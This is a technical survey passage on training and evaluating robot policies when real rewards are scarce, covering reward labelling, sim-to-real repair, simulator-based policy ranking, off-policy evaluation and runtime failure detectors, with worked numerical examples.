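When each reward takes money or someone's time to obtain, the designer has to choose which ones to collect. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) start with recorded transitions that have no rewards and a budget for labelling a fixed number of states. They fill in the missing rewards with zero or the lowest possible value and train by Q-learning. The most useful labels were those along the best route and those that help the policy return to it after a mistake. With well-chosen labels, the policy came close to optimal using far fewer rewards than full labelling requires.

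Simple rules for choosing which states to label include picking those that occur most often in the recordings, or those that lead to the most valuable state found so far. A greedy search does well in many of the tests. It adds one state at a time, always the one whose label most improves the trained policy. To choose 10 of 100 states, it evaluates about 1,000 choices instead of all 17 trillion possible sets. Each evaluation needs the return of the resulting policy, so for a robot without rewards, the search has to run in the simulator. The quality of the chosen labels then depends on how accurately the simulator reflects which states matter.

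### What real rewards buy

How much a few real rewards help depends on what is wrong with the simulator. Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, shows that a simulator can be useless even if it is wrong about only one action in one state. In the example, a robot on a grid must find the only gate in a long wall to reach a reward. The simulator is correct except that it leaves out the gate, so it predicts that no policy can reach the reward, and the robot has to try every part of the wall. A simulator that shows the gate in the wrong place is no better, because once the robot corrects that error, it is left with a model that has no gate.

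Jiang requires a useful simulator to be optimistic, meaning that its best return must be at least the best real return, even after any subset of its errors is corrected. A simulator that shows five gates, one of them real, meets this condition, and the robot tries at most four false gates before it finds the real one. Errors that make the simulated task too easy are therefore better than errors that make it too hard, provided the robot can safely run into a wall.

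The repair algorithm takes turns between the simulator and reality:

1. Find the best policy in the current model.
2. Run it in reality and estimate its return. If this is close enough to the model's prediction, stop.
3. Otherwise, keep running the policy until it has taken some action in some state often enough, replace the model's next-state probabilities there with the recorded frequencies, and return to step 1.

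A policy that gets clearly less reward than the model predicted must be visiting places where the model is wrong, so the new data are likely to fall there. The number of real episodes needed grows with the number of wrong entries in the model, not with the size of the state space. For episodes of $H$ steps, $W$ wrong entries and an allowed loss of $\epsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1, it is of order $W^2H^4/\epsilon^3$, up to logarithmic factors. With one wrong entry, ten steps and an allowed loss of 0.1, that is still 10 million episodes.

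The repairs use only transitions, but the return matters in step 2. A robot can calculate the return if it can observe everything in its reward formula. Otherwise, it would not know that its policy needed repair or when to stop. Jiang also proves that no algorithm that collects all its real data in advance can match the guarantee, so the exchange has to go back and forth.

A robot learns faster from rewards if it explores well. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that simulated and real next-state probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ everywhere. The simulator's best policy then loses at most $2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ in reality. A robot that explores by adding random variation to this policy may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes to do better than a loss proportional to $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$. In the example behind this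 result, the best real policy chooses the first of two actions at each of the $H$ steps, but the simulator's best policy always chooses the second, so random variation almost never produces the whole correct sequence.

Their remedy is to train a set of exploration policies in the simulator that together reach as many different situations as possible. The robot runs them in reality, adds random actions and learns the task from the rewards it collects. If the simulator is accurate enough, the number of real episodes needed grows polynomially with the episode length $H$ instead of exponentially. However, the bound grows as $H^{16}/\epsilon^8$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed loss. For a loss of 0.1 and ignoring other factors, it is lower than $2^H$ only for episodes longer than about 140 steps. The practical case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

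Wagenmaker and colleagues had a real Franka arm learn to push a puck to the edge of a table. They first trained 15 exploration policies in simulation, rewarding them for the task and for behaving differently from one another. A depth camera tracked the real puck so that the reward could be computed during learning. With the exploration policies, the arm learned the task in all six runs. Fine-tuning the policy that had solved the task in simulation failed in all six, even though its training had included randomized friction. That policy rarely produced data the robot could have used to learn what was wrong.

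Fine-tuning with real rewards can also ruin a working policy. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 real-world training runs with an arm that lifts a cube, a four-legged robot and a small race car. The critic trained in simulation overestimates some actions under the real dynamics. The policy then chooses those actions more often, which takes the robot into situations where the critic is even less accurate.

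As and colleagues slow the policy's updates until the critic has caught up. The critic trains on half old and half new data at first, then gradually shifts to new data only. Without the old data, the robot first runs the unchanged policy for a few episodes (5 for the car and the four-legged robot). The policy then updates once for every 20 critic updates, at a lower learning rate. If each critic update removes a tenth of the critic's error, 20 updates leave 12% of it to distort the policy, compared with 90% after one. When the policy was updated as often as the critic, training did not improve it on any of the three robots. With the full recipe, the arm grasped the cube almost every time after about ten minutes, though a person still had to reset the robot after each episode.

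If a learned reward takes the place of the real one, the critic adapts to the learned reward, including its errors.

### Checking a substitute before training on it

A designer should first test the substitute reward on real recordings with hand-written labels, and collect more failures than successes, because scoring a failure as a success is the most harmful error. The reward must correctly reject about 300 failures, with no mistakes, before the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on failures is below 1%. The designer should also count errors separately for each robot, camera position and type of failure, since an average can hide one type that the reward always passes.

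The designer can use the simulator, where the true reward is available, to find errors in the substitute reward that a new policy would exploit. Recordings of the old policy cannot show these. They train a policy in simulation on the substitute alone and plot the true and substitute returns. If the true return starts to fall while the substitute return keeps rising, the policy has found an error. Correctly labelled attempts from that stage are good additional training examples for the detector. The number of updates before the fall gives a rough limit for training on the real robot. The test is more informative if the simulated cameras, objects and friction differ from those the detector trained on.

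After each update on the real robot, a person can label a few of the attempts that the substitute reward scored highest. If half of those attempts scored high only because the gripper blocked the view, 20 labels will almost certainly include one. If only a tenth did, there is a 12% chance that 20 labels will include none, so the checks have to continue throughout training. When a check finds such an attempt, the robot should go back to the weights it had before the update, and the detector should be trained on the new examples before the robot's training resumes.

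## Choosing a policy and noticing its failures without measured returns

Training usually produces several finished policies, from different random seeds, parameter ranges or adaptation methods, and the designer must choose one for the robot. The designer knows their returns in simulation but not in reality, so the choice rests on simulated scores, a few real attempts that people watch and label, or both. The operator has a similar problem after deployment, because there is no measured reward to show when the policy begins to fail.

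### Ranking and level

Suppose five policies have these success rates, of which the designer sees only the simulated ones:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.55 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$, and there are $n$ policies, it is

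$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 6}{5\times 24}=0.7 .$$

A rank correlation of 1 means the simulated and real orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Policy A, the best in simulation, has a real success rate of 0.5, which is 0.1 lower than B's. The correlation alone does not determine this loss. A simulator that ranked the policies B, D, A, E, C would have a rank correlation of only 0.3, but its top policy would be the best in reality.

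A designer also needs to know how often the chosen policy will actually succeed. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on surgical robots, measures the error in simulated success rates as the average simulated rate minus the average real one. For the policies here, that is 0.70 − 0.47 = 0.23. If the job requires a success rate of 0.8, A and B meet the requirement in simulation, but no policy meets it in reality. Subtracting 0.23 from every simulated score would correct the average but not A's score, which is 0.4 too high.

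Studies often report two other measures. Pearson's correlation $r$ measures how close the pairs of scores lie to a straight line, and it is 0.79 in the example. It ignores the overall level of the scores, and *SimFoundry* (2026) points out that it does not directly test whether the simulator ranks the policies correctly. Mean maximum rank violation tests this directly. For each policy, it finds the policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and takes the largest difference in real score, then averages these differences over all policies. The differences are 0.1 for A and B, 0.05 for C and zero for D and E, so the mean is 0.05.

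### Simulators held out from training

A policy's score is least reliable in the simulators it was trained in, because it has had millions of steps to find their errors. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can perform very well in simulation by exploiting one simulator's corner cases. The designer should therefore keep some simulators out of training and score the candidate policies in those.

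A useful held-out simulator has something the training simulator lacked, such as a different physics engine or an extra physical effect. In humanoid tests by Cha and colleagues, adding springs to the joints hurt the ordinary policies far more than slightly widening the parameter ranges did.

Picking the highest of many scores also favours lucky policies. If 20 candidates all have a true simulated success rate of 0.7 and each gets 100 test runs, the highest score will be about 0.79 on average. The designer can remove this bias by retesting the winner on new episodes, preferably in simulators that were not used to select it.

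Unlabelled recordings help to decide how much weight to give each held-out simulator. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time in a slippery-floor simulator and 40% in a rough-floor one, while another succeeds 70% of the time in both. With equal weights, the second policy has the higher average, 70% to 65%. If the recordings put 80% of the weight on the slippery floor, the first has the higher average, 80% to 70%. The simulator that best predicts the recordings may not rank the policies best, a problem called objective mismatch. The recordings also come from an older policy, so they may not cover situations reached by a candidate that moves differently.

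### How well simulated scores have predicted real ones

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a two- to five-minute video scan of a real scene into a simulated copy, with less than 20 minutes of human work. They compared four vision-language-action policies in six real scenes and their copies, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy and scene. Pearson's correlation between real and simulated performance averaged 0.9 across scenes, with a minimum of 0.81. On LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all the same policies scored between 90% and 95%. Their real performance ranged from poor to good, so LIBERO was little help in ranking them.

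The result depended on a short period of extra training. Jain and colleagues first trained each policy for 1,000 more steps on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, mainly to adapt it to simulated images. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and it fell again when the extra training ran much longer.

Other simulators did less well. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies on nine tasks in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. It changed the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the object, and compared the simulated and real rankings under each change. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. Light training on REALM data raised its correlation to 0.875. The average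 correlation revealed little about whether a simulator would pick the best real policy. The top policy in simulation was also the best real one under three of the four changes for both VLA-Arena and REALM, and under two of three for SIMPLER.

Simulators that generate video with a neural network have also produced scores that correlate strongly with real ones. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies, and finds that more trials improve the agreement. *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds its scenes differently, reports a correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested four tasks with 20 starting positions each and found that simulated scores correlated strongly with real ones but were slightly too high. Such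 a simulator can help choose a policy but will overstate its success.

These studies compare few policies, and a random ordering of five policies has a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the true one about 12% of the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) could check its agreement with reality on only one task, with three policies. The policies compared also tend to differ a lot in quality, whereas a designer often has to choose among nearly identical policies from the same training run.

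A more serious limit is that these policies learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. Reinforcement learning in a simulator, unlike imitation, rewards policies for exploiting the simulator's errors, so the correlations may be lower for policies trained that way, at least when the scoring simulator shares errors with the training one.

### A few real attempts with labels

A person can watch a real attempt and record whether it succeeded, but such labels are too slow to collect in large numbers. If a policy succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 36% to 81%. If policies A and B have real success rates of 50% and 60%, 20 attempts with each would put B ahead only about three times in four, and it would take about 130 attempts with each to put B ahead 95% of the time. It therefore makes sense to reject the weak candidates in simulation and keep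 the real attempts for the last two or three.

Simulated runs can also make the real ones more informative. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the same attempts in both worlds, such as picking up the same object from the same position. If $Y_i$ is the real score of attempt $i$, $f_i$ its simulated score, and $f'_j$ the score of an additional simulated attempt, one form of their estimate is

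$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f'_j .$$

Suppose 60 paired attempts succeed 50% of the time in reality and 70% in simulation, and 2,000 further simulated attempts succeed 72% of the time. The estimated real success rate is 0.72 − (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.52. Subtracting the paired difference corrects the simulator's average error, so the estimate is right on average however wrong the simulator is, provided that the designer draws all the attempts at random from the conditions of interest.

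The benefit depends on whether the simulator predicts which attempts fail. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, their difference has lower variance than the real scores only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. This correlation is measured across attempts by one policy, so it can be too low even when the simulator ranks policies well.

Badithela and colleagues took a policy trained only to pick up a tomato and tested it on other objects, with 60 objects per estimate and five real attempts per object. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by more than a quarter. For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was more than 20%. When they tested the second policy from only three easier starting positions,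 the correlation fell to −0.05 and the simulations gave no benefit. Even 50,000 simulations could not narrow the interval below a limit set by the 60 pairs of real and simulated results.

Testers can save further trials by deciding when to stop and what to test. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with confidence bounds that stay valid whenever the tester stops, so the tester can check the result after every real run. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) chooses each new camera position, table height and object position within a budget of 100 trials. Trials chosen this way are not a random sample, so an ordinary average of them can be biased. A model of how success depends on those conditions has to correct for the choice.

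### Why an unscored log is not enough

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would do from the log of an old one. The usual log, as *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes it, contains a situation $X_i$, an action $A_i$ and a reward $R_i$ for each decision. If $\pi_0$ is the old policy and $\pi$ the new one, the basic estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_0(A_i\mid X_i)}\,R_i .$$

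Suppose the old policy pushes a block gently 80% of the time and hard 20% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. Each logged gentle push gets a weight of 0.25, and each hard one a weight of 4. If 40 of 80 gentle pushes and 15 of 20 hard ones succeeded, the new policy's estimated success rate is $(0.25\times40+4\times15)/100=0.7$. Without the rewards, the designer can still compute the weights, but they measure only how much more or less often the new policy would make each push than the old one did.

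Some methods work when only part of the rewards are missing. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) covers logs in which the chance that a reward is missing may depend on the reward itself, and one of its simulated data sets lacks 11.6% of the rewards. If all rewards are missing, the designer has to create some first, for instance by having people label recorded attempts or by using a success detector and accepting its errors.

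Even with labels, reweighting can fail. In a task with many steps, the estimate multiplies the ratios from each step. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 9,100, so a few logged attempts dominate the result. A deployed robot also often has a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation. If a new policy would take a different action, the log contains no examples of it, and reweighting cannot supply them.

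### Alarms from observations

Once a policy is running, the robot can compute warning scores from its own data. Four kinds of score are common:

- The input looks unlike those in successful runs.
- The outcome differs from what a model predicted. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the error of a network that predicts how the objects in a scene will move.
- Several models disagree about what to do.
- One policy's successive plans conflict. A policy may plan 50 actions and carry out five before planning again, so 45 of the old actions overlap with the new plan. *FailureSpot* (2026) includes a detector that compares these overlapping actions.

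A score needs a threshold, and designers often set it from successful runs alone because causing failures on purpose is dangerous. Conformal prediction is one way to do this. With 50 successful runs, the designer records the highest score in each and uses the second-highest of these 50 values as the threshold. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 2/51 chance, or about 4%, of exceeding it. With only ten successful runs, the lowest limit this method can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%. Someone must still confirm that the runs used to set the threshold succeeded.

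This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also no longer holds when conditions change, which is when the operator most needs the monitor. *SAFECAST* (2026) examines whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more reliable under such changes.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two scores in a method called FIPER. One measures how unfamiliar the recent inputs are. The other samples many plans for the same moment and measures how scattered they are. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high. Averaged over three simulated and two real tasks, the results depended strongly on the threshold and on whether one high score was enough:

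| Rule for raising an alarm | Threshold | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Varies over time, no guarantee | 91% | 65% |
| Both scores high | Varies over time, guaranteed | 72% | 84% |
| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 43% |
| Either score high | Varies over time, no guarantee | 100% | 5% |

The false-alarm guarantee does not cover the setting that detects 91% of failures. Even with the guaranteed threshold, 16% of successes caused an alarm, although the nominal limit was at most 10%. One likely reason is that the tests included successes under changed conditions.

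Unfamiliar inputs are a poor sign of failure when a policy can handle many new situations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) instead train two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders, and measure how much they disagree while generating an action. This method raised fewer false alarms than two detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but did not catch more failures. It raised no alarm on 81% of successes, compared with 58% and 54% for the two detectors. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and this pass rate, was 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. The better of the two detectors had a balanced accuracy of 64%, which implies that it caught about 70%.

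Running the second copy also added 89 milliseconds on the real robot, making each decision about one and a half times as long. Four copies raised balanced accuracy on the robot from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. A faster version, which adds noise to one policy's weights instead of training a second copy, reached 68% and added 29 milliseconds.

Even a good detector gives many false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the detector catches 91% of failures and passes 65% of successes. The operator gets about 378 alarms, of which only 45 or 46 are real. The alarm rate can still give good evidence that something has changed. If 38% of attempts normally cause an alarm, 55 alarms in the next 100 attempts are more than three standard errors above normal.

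All four scores can look normal while the robot does the wrong thing. For example, if the owner now wants blocks on the far mark but the robot keeps pushing them to the near one, its inputs are still familiar, its predictions accurate and its plans consistent. The scores can detect unfamiliar conditions and uncertain actions, but detecting a wrong goal requires a person or a signal about the outcome.

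### Fallback and handover

An alarm is useful only if the robot has something safer to do. *Physical AI* lists recovery, safe termination and human assistance as options, and notes that withholding help lowers cost but may make the robot less safe or leave its task unfinished. An arm above an empty table can simply stop, but a walking robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, so it needs a separate controller to bring it to a stable stance. A dressing robot should first reduce its force and then hold still or withdraw, depending on where the sleeve is. The designer has to test these manoeuvres under the conditions that cause alarms, since they may fail there too.

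The alarm must also come early enough. In the FIPER tests, the setting with the 91% detection rate raised its correct alarms, on average, 30% of the way through the maximum length of an attempt, and the guaranteed setting 47% of the way. For a task with a 20-second limit, those averages are 6 and 9.4 seconds. The operator may prefer an alarm whenever either score is high if a missed failure could injure someone, but requiring both is more practical if a person has to cross a warehouse for each alarm.

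The operator who takes over can label the attempt, but labels from alarms alone give a biased estimate of the success rate. The operator should also label a random sample of attempts that caused no alarm. In the example of 1,000 attempts, about 622 cause no alarm, and four or five of those are failures. An operator would have to label about 400 attempts without alarms to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

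### Changes that the current policy cannot reveal

Some changes do not show up in the robot's data, even when it sees its reward after every action. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator who chooses a policy in a simulator fitted to past data and then records the outcomes of that policy. In its example, a shop sells out every day, so it never learns whether customers would have bought more. Refitting the simulator to these sales does not help if each order quantity has its own estimate, because the estimate for a larger order does not change.

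Parikh and colleagues prove how expensive this can be. Action A always earns the same amount. Action B starts out worse by $\Delta_0$, but improves by $D$ in every period in which the operator takes A. The two become equal after $T_0=\Delta_0/D$ periods, and the operator, who has no data on B, continues with A. Switching to B at a later time $t$ would earn $D(t-T_0)$ more in each remaining period, and the best time to switch is halfway between $T_0$ and the end. Over a horizon of $T$ periods, the operator therefore loses at least

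$$D\left(\frac{T+1-T_0}{2}\right)^2-\frac D4 .$$

With $\Delta_0=1$ and $D=0.01$, the actions are equal after 100 periods. The loss is about 101 points if $T$ is 300 and about 402 if $T$ is 500. Refitting the simulator more often does not reduce this loss.

Data from one action can reveal a change in the outcome of another if both outcomes depend on the same hidden cause and the operator knows how. A robot that only pushes gently may still detect that a table has become slippery, and a simulator can then predict what a hard push would do. This requires the robot's actions to have different outcomes for every possible state of the hidden cause. For example, a shop that stocks five bottles and would sell out under both medium and high demand cannot tell from its sales which one it faces.

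Otherwise someone has to try another action, and Parikh and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting loss. Suppose trying B loses at least 2 points when nothing has changed. A test that detects a change 90% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time, then loses at least $2\times(0.90-0.05)=1.7$ points on average in an unchanged world. Limiting this loss therefore limits what the operator can detect. If the operator runs five tests and each may lose at most 0.1 points on average, the overall detection rate can exceed the overall false-alarm rate by no more than $5\times0.1/2=0.25$.

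They compare four strategies in a simulation of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. Waiting means keeping the original policy. Recalibrating means refitting the simulator to the current policy's sales, using a model of how demand affects every order size. Exploring means letting any machine try other orders at any time. One exploring method, UCB, uses optimistic estimates for orders it has seldom tried, and another, Thompson sampling, chooses orders based on a random guess consistent with its data. A bounded experiment assigns random orders to some machines for one day, after the simulator estimates that the loss will stay within a budget. The table shows profit relative to waiting when unsold stock is expensive. The middle column gives medians over five speeds of change.

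| Strategy | Demand rises at most machines, unseen in current sales | Nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Reference | Best possible |
| Recalibrating | +51% | No tests to pay for |
| Exploring with UCB | +35% | −16% to −30% |
| Exploring with Thompson sampling | +50% | −87% to −96% |
| Bounded experiments | +72% | About 2 points below recalibrating |

Experiments are not always worth running. When unsold stock was cheap, no strategy beat waiting by more than about 3%. When it was expensive but demand shifted at only a few machines, recalibrating did best, gaining 12% to 18% at all but the slowest speed of change, and exploring did worse than waiting. Thompson sampling beat the experiments when a widespread change was very slow. The comparison somewhat favours the experiments, because Parikh and colleagues adjusted the experiments' settings on some of the worlds in each group but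 kept one setting throughout for each exploring method.

The simulator was most useful for deciding whether to experiment and estimating what an experiment would cost. Randomly choosing which machines and orders to test worked about as well as choosing them by simulated benefit.

A fleet could run the same kind of experiment by having a few robots try a harder push for a day. Without rewards, people have to label the results unless the change shows up in the robots' motion. The budget limits only the simulated loss, and the real loss can be larger if the simulator is wrong about the untried action. For an action that could hurt someone, such as pulling a sleeve with more force, the first trials should therefore be on a mannequin.
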